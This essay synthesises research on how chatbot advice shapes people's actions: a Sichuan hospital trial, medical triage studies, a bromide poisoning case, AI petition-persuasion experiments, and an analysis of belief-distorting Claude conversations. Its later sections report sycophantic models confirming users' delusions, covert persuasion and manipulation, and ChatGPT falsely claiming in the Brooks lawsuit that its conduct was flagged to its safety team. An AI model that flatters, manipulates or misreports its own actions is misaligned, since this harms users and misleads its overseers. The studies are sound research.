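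Chance could explain some of this, as the margin of error runs from about 5 to 21 points. General warnings about medicines may have put patients off traditional ones, or doctors may have waited for test results before prescribing anything. The hospital's message may also have affected some patients who never opened the link, in which case dividing by 17% exaggerates the effect of using the chatbot.

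It is also less certain that the chatbot's caution caused the fall. Participants in the pension experiment saw either cautious or aggressive advice, but all the patients in Sichuan who used the chatbot got the same cautious version. Some may have wanted less medicine because they had learned that their symptoms were minor. A trial comparing this chatbot with a less cautious one could separate the two explanations. Without such a trial, the best evidence that caution played a role is that prescriptions fell while tests rose, in line with the chatbot's advice.

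### The doctor as a second decision-maker

Doctors often knew that a patient had consulted a chatbot. Among users who answered a survey after the visit, 81% said they had told the doctor. Nobody had told the doctors about the experiment, but those whose patients could get the link guessed that 25% of their patients had used AI, while unexposed doctors guessed 16%.

The effect of the advice on the visit depended a good deal on the doctor. After the experiment, the researchers asked the doctors how helpful they found medical knowledge that patients had picked up elsewhere. With doctors who called it very helpful, the link lowered prescriptions by about 10 points and raised testing by about 9. With the other doctors, testing hardly changed, but prescriptions still fell by 3.5 points. Chen and colleagues write that the effects were "largely absent" among doctors who stressed their own authority,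 but prescriptions fell by about 3 points with those doctors too. Prescriptions may have fallen even with less receptive doctors because patients can get fewer medicines by not asking for them, whereas an extra test needs the doctor's agreement.

Doctors might instead have ordered tests to protect themselves from patients who seemed ready to argue. The researchers think this is less likely, because the rise came mainly from doctors who welcomed patients' input. But they asked doctors about these attitudes only after the month ended, so a few good or bad conversations with well-prepared patients could have influenced the answers.

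Doctors' previous prescribing habits also mattered. The fall in traditional Chinese medicine came mostly from doctors who had prescribed more of it than their department's median in the months before, since doctors who seldom prescribed it had little to cut.

The doctors did not carry the advice over to other patients. Patients in the control group got about as many prescriptions and tests as those in the unexposed group, and the difference between the two sets of doctors disappeared once the links stopped. This is a weak test of whether doctors learn from such patients, because patients had used the chatbot before only about 9% of the online-booked visits to the 117 doctors. Doctors might respond differently if they heard the same advice from half of their patients. The effect on testing may have lasted for the patients who had received the link. From October to December, they were still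 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test at a visit, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while their prescriptions were back to normal.

The patients seem to have had their influence during the appointment rather than afterwards. Those with the link turned up, bought the medicines their doctors prescribed and completed their tests about as often as everyone else. Yet when surveyed, 84.5% of them said they would follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% in the other two groups. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and slightly fewer of those with the link did, so the hospital's records are better evidence of what people did.

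It is hard to measure how often patients bring a chatbot's suggestions to the doctor. Tan and colleagues at Google gave American adults either a chatbot built to prepare them for an appointment or a plainer one based on the same model. Among those who filled in a survey, 74% of people who used the specialised chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57% of those who used the plainer one. Two weeks later, only 59 respondents had seen a doctor. About seven in ten of them said they had raised the topics they had prepared, and this share was nearly the same for both chatbots. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so some of these patients might have raised the same topics anyway.

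### Whether the patients gained

Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients were better off. Doctors in China are known to overprescribe antibiotics, and the evidence for many traditional remedies is poor, so some of the prescriptions that patients no longer received were probably unnecessary. But the hospital's records do not show which prescriptions a patient needed. Some of the extra tests may have found real illness, while others may have wasted money. The drop in patients' willingness to follow advice could also be good or bad, depending on the advice.

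The available outcomes do not settle whether patients made better decisions. As in the pension experiment, a model can clearly affect decisions without improving them. Patients with the link were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, from a level of 16%, but this result was only marginally significant. They might have recovered sooner or just felt less need to come back. Spending on medicines fell by about 7 yuan (roughly one US dollar) per visit. The estimated rise in spending on tests was about the same size but statistically uncertain, and total spending did not detectably change.

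### Judging symptoms without a doctor

To test whether advice from language models leads to better decisions, Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had doctors write ten cases with known right answers. In one, a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine being the patient. Each person chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

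About 43% of all answers gave the right course of action, with no significant difference between people who had a model and the control group. People with a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the control group. But when the researchers gave the full cases directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time.

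In transcripts of conversations with real people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. One reason is that people left out details. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

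The rest of the loss came after the model replied, when participants often left relevant conditions from the conversation out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

Doctors are trained to prevent the first of these losses by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests of medical models begin after someone has already turned the patient's problem into a clear question. It cites an old study by Hampton and colleagues in which the doctor's diagnosis, based on the referral letter and the patient's own account, agreed with the final one for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

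Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are all old now. Newer models would probably score higher on the written cases, but the researchers consider it unclear whether people would do better with them. Two lines of work from 2026 do not settle this because they tested models without human users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* summarises results from Ramaswamy and colleagues, who evaluated ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. In more than half of the emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the message included family or friends playing down the symptoms.

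*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on similar cases, presented partly as messages a patient might write. The measured failure rate depended partly on the test's format, so a poor score on a rigid questionnaire may not mean poor performance in ordinary conversation. The researchers could not include ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region.

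These results differ from those in Sichuan, where a single reply apparently changed many patients' care, perhaps partly because the advice was of a different kind. A model needs the right details to name the right illness, and the user then has to remember the right suggestion. A large share of the Sichuan replies included the message that tests are worthwhile and medicines need care, whatever the patient had typed, and that message is easy to remember. The patients there also took it to a doctor, who could ask for the missing details.

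People may not notice when a chatbot has served them badly. In the trial by Tan and colleagues, independent doctors rated the quality of some of the conversations, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with how prepared or satisfied the patients felt.

### Bromide instead of salt

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. He reported taking no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the doctors held him involuntarily. The cause was bromide, a chemical relative of the chloride in table salt. Sedatives once contained it, and in the early twentieth century it may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions. The man's blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper normal limit. He recovered over three weeks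 in hospital.

As the patient improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that all the advice was about cutting down on sodium (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*). He had studied nutrition at college and decided to try cutting out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

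The blood test confirms the bromide, but the doctors could not establish what ChatGPT had told the patient because they had no record of the conversation. They could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4. He said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, and the doctors add that this was "likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". The output may therefore have correctly answered a different question, like the correct visa advice that left two Spanish travellers stuck at the airport.

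The doctors also asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This shows that a user could get such an answer, but not that the man did, because replies vary with the wording of the question and the earlier conversation.

He had already decided to give up chloride when he asked ChatGPT, so it probably contributed only the choice of bromide as a substitute. Without ChatGPT, he might have abandoned the plan or found bromide on a chemistry website. The doctors think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have suggested bromide. Unlike the patients in Sichuan, he didn't need anyone else's agreement, because sodium bromide is sold online without a prescription.

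According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, a later account of the case, OpenAI responded in 2025 that it was working to make its products prompt users to seek professional advice. Such a prompt might well have stopped this man, who had no medical reason to take bromide. In Sichuan, people who were about to see a doctor anyway received similarly cautious advice, and some of them may have gone without a medicine they needed. The effect of a developer's caution therefore depends on what the user would otherwise have done.

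Doctors can correct a chatbot's advice only if they know about it. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that American malpractice law may come to require doctors to ask patients whether they have had prescribing advice from AI. They cite a test in which ChatGPT reported no problem with combining Paxlovid, a Covid treatment, with the heart drug verapamil, a combination that any prescriber would recognise as dangerous. In the bromide case, the usual question about medicines and supplements did not reveal what the man was taking, perhaps because he thought of it as salt.

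## Petitions and donations: when changing minds and causing action come apart

The man who ate bromide probably acted on ChatGPT's answer without changing his mind about salt. People can also act without changing their minds when a chatbot tries to persuade them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which language models tried to get people to sign real petitions. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was mainly among people who already agreed with the petition.

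The experiments took place in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, some of whom took part in both. Each participant rated their support for one of eight petitions on a seven-point scale. The topics included nuclear weapons, facial recognition, the voting system and the treatment of pigs. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to talk with an AI about either the petition or a neutral topic, such as recycling. They told leading models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, to persuade the participant to sign without revealing this aim. Conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. Afterwards, everyone rated the petition again and had a chance to sign it.

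To sign, participants had to go to a separate web page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition and click a button. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The results therefore show what people did, not just what they reported.

### How much signing and giving rose

The persuasion effect is the difference in outcomes between people who had a conversation designed to persuade them and a control group. For signing a petition, it was 12.8 percentage points in 2025 and 19.7 in 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, reports that the share who signed rose from about 21% to about 40%, which matches the 2026 experiment. This means that about half of the people who signed after a persuasive conversation would have signed anyway.

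Hackenburg and colleagues tried several new persuasion strategies in 2026, but these can't explain the whole increase. Both experiments included an instruction to give the participant facts about the issue, which raised signing by about 12 points in 2025 and 16 in 2026. The newer models may have been better at persuading people, or the two petitions added in 2026 may have been easier to promote.

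The persuasive conversations had smaller effects on how much money people gave or raised. In 2025, participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give some of it to the organisation behind the petition. The conversations raised the average donation by 8p, or 4.9% of the bonus. Participants could also raise money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. Those who had talked about the petition made 2.3 more clicks on average, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded from the analysis.

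Participants could then redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. People who had talked about the petition were 11.3 points more likely to leave the money where it was, which cost them nothing. In 2026, participants decided where 25p of the researchers' money should go, and the conversations made them 6.1 points more likely to choose the petition's organisation.

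It is hard to tell from these figures how much less willing people were to give than to sign, because the effect on signing is measured as a share of people and the effect on gifts as a share of money. The models were also trying to get signatures, so conversations aimed at donations might have raised more.

### Changing opinions and collecting signatures

The conversations increased support for the petition as well as signatures. In 2026, support rose by 0.15 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 56th percentile. If people signed because the model had convinced them, the conversations that raised support the most should also have produced the most signatures.

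Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by comparing different versions of the conversation. In 2025 they used five models with three kinds of instructions each, making 15 versions, and calculated each version's persuasion effects on support and on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In 2026 they compared eight persuasion strategies in the same way and found a correlation of 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

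Participants also reported how much they had learned. In 2025, the versions that people learned more from also changed their opinions more, with a correlation of 0.87. But learning had no detectable relationship with the effect on signing (−0.15). The 2026 figures were almost the same, at 0.85 and −0.16.

Participants' ratings of their own learning are indirect evidence, because people may feel they have learned more from a chatbot they agree with. Comparing participants whose chatbots were randomly assigned different instructions is more informative. In 2025, instructing the chatbot to supply facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other persuasive instructions. But it raised petition signing by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others.

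The eight strategies in 2026 were:

- facts about the issue
- facts about what one person's action can achieve
- appeals to emotion
- planning when and how to act
- appeals to the participant's self-image
- increasing commitment
- anticipated regret
- a combined approach, in which the model could choose among the others

Facts about the issue were among the most effective at changing opinions but produced the smallest increase in signing, 16.2 points. The combined approach produced the largest, 23.7 points, followed by planning (21.2) and increasing commitment (20.6).

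Even so, the strategy that was least effective at getting people to sign was about two-thirds as effective as the best. The strategies differed much more in their effect on support, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Other research also suggests that a chatbot's style may have little effect on what people do. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people gave slightly more to chatbots with a pessimistic tone than to optimistic ones, but the difference was borderline statistically significant.

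### People who already agreed

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared people who had strongly supported the petition beforehand (a rating of 6 or 7) with everyone else. The conversations increased signing mostly among the strong supporters, but changed opinions mostly among the others.

Political scientists distinguish between persuading people, which means changing their minds, and mobilising them, which means getting them to act on what they already think. Either can happen without the other. Suppose 50 people rate a petition 2 out of 7 and another 50 rate it 6. One chatbot offers facts that move everyone at 2 up to 3. Average support rises by half a point, but nobody else signs, because people at 3 still oppose the petition. Another chatbot changes nobody's rating but gets ten of the people at 6 to sign when they otherwise wouldn't have bothered.

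The researchers checked whether supporters' views appeared unchanged only because they were already at or near the top of the scale, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern. But they had not planned the comparison between supporters and others in advance, so its result is less certain than the overall effect on signing.

A user can therefore act on an output without first forming a new belief about the issue. Someone who has opposed facial recognition for years may sign a petition against it because a chatbot brought it up. The conversation affected their decision to act, but not their belief about facial recognition. They may still have formed other beliefs, such as that petitions work or that signing takes only a minute. Hackenburg and colleagues asked about support for the petition and the organisation, so their attitude results would not show such a change.

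Checking a chatbot's statements for errors would not reveal this effect, because every statement could be true. Asking users about their opinions before and after the conversation could also miss it. Such surveys could also exaggerate the chatbot's practical influence if it changed many opinions that nobody acted on.

### How strong the evidence is

The two correlations are weak evidence on their own. With only 15 versions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. For the eight strategies, the range is about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong. Each strategy's effect on signing also has a margin of error of three or four points, which is large when the highest and lowest effects are only 7.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues planned the correlation test before the 2026 experiment, but chose it after the 2025 one.

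The correlations also compare versions of the conversation, not individual people. A correlation near zero means only that a version's effect on opinions did little to predict its effect on signing. Within each version, the people who changed their minds might still have been the most likely to sign.

Other results from the same experiments are more convincing. The 15 versions were enough to reveal a strong relationship between learning and opinions, so they would probably have revealed a similarly strong one between opinions and signing. At least one strategy in 2026 also barely changed average support, although every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points. That is hard to explain if people sign only after a chatbot has persuaded them, unless the strategy made some people more supportive and others less so, and the changes cancelled out.

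It is less clear that the persuasion strategies caused most of the signatures. The control group discussed a topic such as recycling instead of the petition, so the persuasion effect includes the effect of spending seven minutes thinking about the petition. Discussing the petition may also have made people suspect that the researchers wanted them to sign. A control group that discussed the petition with a neutral chatbot would show how much the attempt to persuade added. The eight strategies had similar effects on signing, which suggests that much of the increase came from something they shared, perhaps the attention to the cause or the request to sign.

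Experiments by other researchers also found that opinions and actions can change separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Some participants talked to the model, which secretly argued for one side, while others read cards that favoured one side. On public policy, the model changed more opinions than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but not more willing to donate. On health, it changed some people's preferences between two food supplements without making them more willing to pay for a trial. In an investment task, however, both opinions and willingness to risk money changed.

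The campaign groups, supplements and funds in those experiments were fictitious, so the experiments measured what people agreed to do. As with the petitions, the model's tactics made surprisingly little difference. When the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, these appeared in 30.3% of its replies on public policy, compared with 8.8% without that instruction. The instruction did not make people detectably more likely to sign or donate.

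In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models could raise or lower Americans' belief in a conspiracy theory. But only the conversations arguing against the theory had a large effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterward. People who had become more inclined to believe a conspiracy theory may have been reluctant to promote it in public, because a post or a signature can affect a person's reputation in a way that a private change of opinion does not.

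### Ordinary users and harder acts

Participants in the petition experiments earned about £12 an hour to talk to a model. But most people who use a chatbot to plan a meal or fix a spreadsheet have no reason to spend seven minutes on a petition about pigs. An ordinary chatbot also isn't instructed to collect signatures or money, and Maier and colleagues found that discussing a donation with one did not change how much people gave.

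Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week on topics of their choice. For some participants, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation in a survey, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, these effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

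The hidden instructions had little effect partly because the subject seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had added suggested topics and economic news to the site to create more openings, but the chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. The mentions were also short. Even among people who saw the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

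These results make it doubtful that the effects on petition signing would carry over to ordinary chatbot use, but they aren't conclusive, because Velez and colleagues measured attitudes rather than actions and their chatbot argued against what users already thought. The petition experiments suggest that people who already agree are the most likely to act. A chatbot might need only a sentence to tell a supporter of basic income about a petition, and nobody in the eight-week experiment received that kind of message.

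The difficulty of getting people's attention also reduces AI's cost advantage. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. An organisation mobilising its own supporters may get their attention more easily, since it often has their contact details and they have some reason to reply. US campaigns are already experimenting with AI in text conversations with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

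Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence so far of large-scale AI persuasion outside studies. For petitions, such evidence would be hard to find. A signature prompted by a chatbot looks the same as any other, and a signer who already supported the cause might not think the chatbot had persuaded them of anything.

Signing a petition is also easy. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether the effects extend to higher-stakes decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated. One act may also not lead to another. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot raised more for charity than professional fundraisers did, but it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

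## Long conversations that end in drastic acts

In the petition experiments, the people who signed had talked to a chatbot for only a few minutes. Other people have talked to one for days or weeks and then left a partner, moved house or announced a great discovery to strangers. The evidence on such acts comes from chat records, experiments on milder conflicts, and lawsuits.

### Classifying conversations without reading them

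The 1.5 million conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations for them. A small model first removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe" and described what the user and the chatbot had done. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The summaries include phrases that illustrate how users talked but are not exact quotations.

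In a test against human ratings, the first filter discarded roughly one in ten relevant conversations. The researchers also noticed that some summaries did not quite match the conversations they described, and they warn against treating their rates as precise.

Most of the ratings measure a conversation's potential to distort beliefs or actions. A conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, Claude agrees that the government is plotting against the user, whether or not the user ends up believing it. It has severe potential to distort actions if the user hands over decisions in many areas of life to Claude. When a conversation had moderate or severe potential, Opus 4.5 also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as the user thanking Claude for opening their eyes, mentioning something they had done because of a false belief, or regretting a message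 they had sent.

| What the model found | Share of conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted or acted on a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs of an act that the user regretted or that went against their values | 0.018% | 270 |

The analysis of distorted beliefs drew on 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. If those were all the conversations with such potential, about one in ten (720) showed signs that the user had adopted the belief. The same calculation for actions gives about one in fifty (270 of 13,172), perhaps because a user who regrets an act has to come back and say so. It would be a mistake to divide the 720 by the 1,140 severe conversations alone, because many of the 720 may have had only moderate potential, which is much more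 common.

### What the users did

Some users who had adopted a distorted belief ended relationships, moved away, filed documents or confronted people they thought were conspiring against them. Others cancelled subscriptions or prepared public announcements. According to one summary of about 50 cases, the consequences included financial losses, legal trouble and isolation. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended.

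The users behind the 0.018% had typically sent a message that Claude had drafted or coached them through, for example to a former partner or a relative. Many regretted it immediately. Some messages led to arguments, and some recipients blocked the sender.

A model cannot always identify a false belief from the transcript alone. Some of the users thought that someone was secretly in love with them or had committed fraud, and a few may have been right. But the conversations also included claims that dead people were alive and stalking the user, which are more clearly false.

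### Asking for confirmation and building on it

The conversations about distorted beliefs often followed a pattern. A user who suspected that colleagues were watching them would describe a technical glitch or an odd remark at work and ask, in effect, "am I crazy?" Claude would reply that the user was right, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN". The user would treat this as proof, reinterpret another event to fit, and ask again. In the most severe group of this kind, the cycle repeated 30 to 50 times or more, and the supposed conspiracy grew to include relatives, employers or intelligence agencies. In another group, users came to believe they were prophets or divine beings.

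Most of the conversations about beliefs escalated like this. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier agreement. Conversations in which users handed over decisions were more likely to stay at the same level, with the user returning for the next message or step.

Claude rarely invented facts in these conversations. Besides agreeing, it most often gave precise answers to questions nobody could answer precisely. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt, which Claude knew only from the user's account. Checking for fabrications, which works well for court citations, would miss most of this behavior.

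The users also contributed a good deal to these outcomes, usually asking Claude to confirm the belief and seldom checking it against anything else. Someone who already felt watched at work might have resigned or confronted a colleague without Claude, and there is no comparison group for the transcripts.

### Four factors that went with more harm

Sharma and colleagues rated four other features of the conversations:

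- authority, when the user places the model's judgement above their own, in extreme cases calling it "Master" and asking permission for everyday decisions
- attachment, when the user treats it as a romantic partner, a close friend or a replacement for a therapist
- dependence, when the user struggles to get through the day without it, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first
- vulnerability, when the user is in distress, for instance after a bereavement or during a serious illness

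The more severe each factor was, the more often the conversation showed signs of realised distortion. Authority and attachment were most strongly linked to these signs. Vulnerability was the most common factor at the severe level, appearing in about one conversation in 300.

These links may partly reflect which cases transcripts capture. A user who depends on Claude is likely to come back and report what happened, while the transcript of someone who asks once and then acts won't show the action. The same model also rated both the factors and the distortion, so a dramatic conversation may have scored high on everything. None of the factors is harmful in itself. Patients, for example, usually have good reason to treat doctors as authorities.

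About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up around 40% of the total.

### Why user approval is a poor guide for training

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. The share was well below average only when there were signs that the user had regretted an act or come to reject a value judgement.

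If an AI wrongly convinces a user that they were right all along, the user has no reason to complain, so a company that trained the AI on thumbs-up ratings would reinforce this kind of answer. The ratings don't show that users would have disliked a more careful answer, because those users never saw one.

Companies often train a preference model to predict which replies people would prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. To test what such a model would reward, the researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited bad answers, generated 32 replies to each and selected the reply that one of Anthropic's preference models scored highest. The selected replies were bad about as often as the replies overall. Anthropic had trained this model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. It did not favour bad answers as strongly as the thumbs ratings suggest, but it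 did little to discourage them.

In the rated sample, distortion potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. Users may have begun to confide more in Claude, or different kinds of users may have started leaving ratings.

### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Chat records cannot isolate the effect of sycophancy, because people who want confirmation are more likely to seek it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people, in which they randomly assigned who got a flattering answer. The version published in *Science* in 2026 had more than 2,400 participants, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026).

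In the first experiment, 804 people imagined they had written a Reddit post about a dispute, such as one over household chores. Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants read an AI response that either agreed with that judgement or took the writer's side. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

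People who got the flattering response felt more in the right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined dispute and 1 point in the real one. They were less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. Yet they trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Participants described both kinds of chatbot as objective about equally often, so many probably did not notice the flattery.

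The 0.49-point drop is the better guide to ordinary life, because those participants were discussing their own conflicts. But it is the difference between a chatbot that always takes the user's side and one that always criticises the user, so some of it may come from the criticism. The experiments also measured only intentions, so we don't know how many people went on to apologise.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict, and those who used the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, but this result makes it more likely that the critical chatbot accounts for part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues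 found.

Flattery had clearer effects over a longer period. Ibrahim and colleagues studied 1,364 people for three weeks. All but a control group discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those with the flattering version reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those with the neutral one. This fits the British trial, where people who received more flattery were more likely to say they had followed the advice. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, users of the flattering version were also slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with them.

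#### Evidence that flattery does not always push people further

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that a sycophantic chatbot can still moderate people's choices. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. They said which way they were leaning, then chose, with or without talking to a chatbot first. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people leaning in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations.

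Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. The likely explanation for the result is that even a flattering chatbot supplies some facts and counterarguments, and that people who are used to flattery discount it. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot much more sycophantic, it brought people together less but still did not drive them apart compared with having no chatbot.

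This is good evidence that sycophantic conversations don't always make people more extreme. We can infer less from it about someone who asks a chatbot forty times whether their family is spying on them and keeps getting the reply "CONFIRMED". Choices moved closer together when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and more objective facts, and those replies contain neither.

The two studies also differ on how much flattery people want. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% most wanted to keep using the flattering one, largely because they felt it understood them. People may want more reassurance about a personal problem than about an investment, and they may dislike excessive flattery.

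### Allan Brooks's mathematical discovery

Allan Brooks, a recruiter and father of three in Ontario, is suing OpenAI over three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails, work and recipes, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI*. In May 2025, he asked it to explain a simple mathematical concept. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that ChatGPT convinced him he had discovered a formula with limitless potential.

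His lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project say he spent more than 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over 21 days, or over 14 hours a day. He wrote about 90,000 words. If the whole conversation ran to a million words, ChatGPT wrote about ten for each of his. The lawyers say he withdrew from his family and business and, at ChatGPT's urging, contacted many people to promote the discovery, which badly damaged his reputation. According to The Logic, the complaint also alleges that ChatGPT told him at least one national security agency was probably watching him.

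Brooks gave up the belief when he showed the mathematics to Google's Gemini, which told him it was wrong. Gemini may have been more likely to answer correctly because it had not spent three weeks agreeing with him. According to the complaint, ChatGPT then admitted misleading him and falsely claimed that its behaviour had been flagged to OpenAI's safety team.

The complaint draws on an analysis of one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. CTV News reports that OpenAI's software tools flagged 83% of those messages for "over-validation", and that more than 85% showed "unwavering agreement". These figures fit the pattern of repeated confirmation in the Claude conversations. They would be more informative alongside scores for ordinary friendly conversations, which might also be fairly high.

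If the transcript is as the complaint describes it, Brooks developed the theory with ChatGPT and probably would not have promoted it otherwise. It is much harder to know whether he would have had some other crisis that spring. Fortune (2025) reports his claim that he had no earlier mental illness, which makes ChatGPT's influence more likely but does not rule out other causes. Even a complete transcript could not show what he would have done if ChatGPT had disagreed with him on the first day.

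His case also cannot show how common such episodes are. Cases reach the courts because something went badly wrong, and lawyers choose which ones to bring. People who had similar conversations but lost interest, or dropped the idea after a friend laughed at it, have nothing to sue over. The Claude study is better evidence of frequency, but it examined each conversation separately and could not track what happened to users afterwards.

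### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Brooks's lawsuit was one of a group against OpenAI. The company called the situations in them "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, according to Fortune. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could be assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Brooks's case.

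The group was still growing in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four new private suits that their lawyers expect to join the group. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in the same week, and Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly allege that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. They also cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that it manipulated users and made them dependent.

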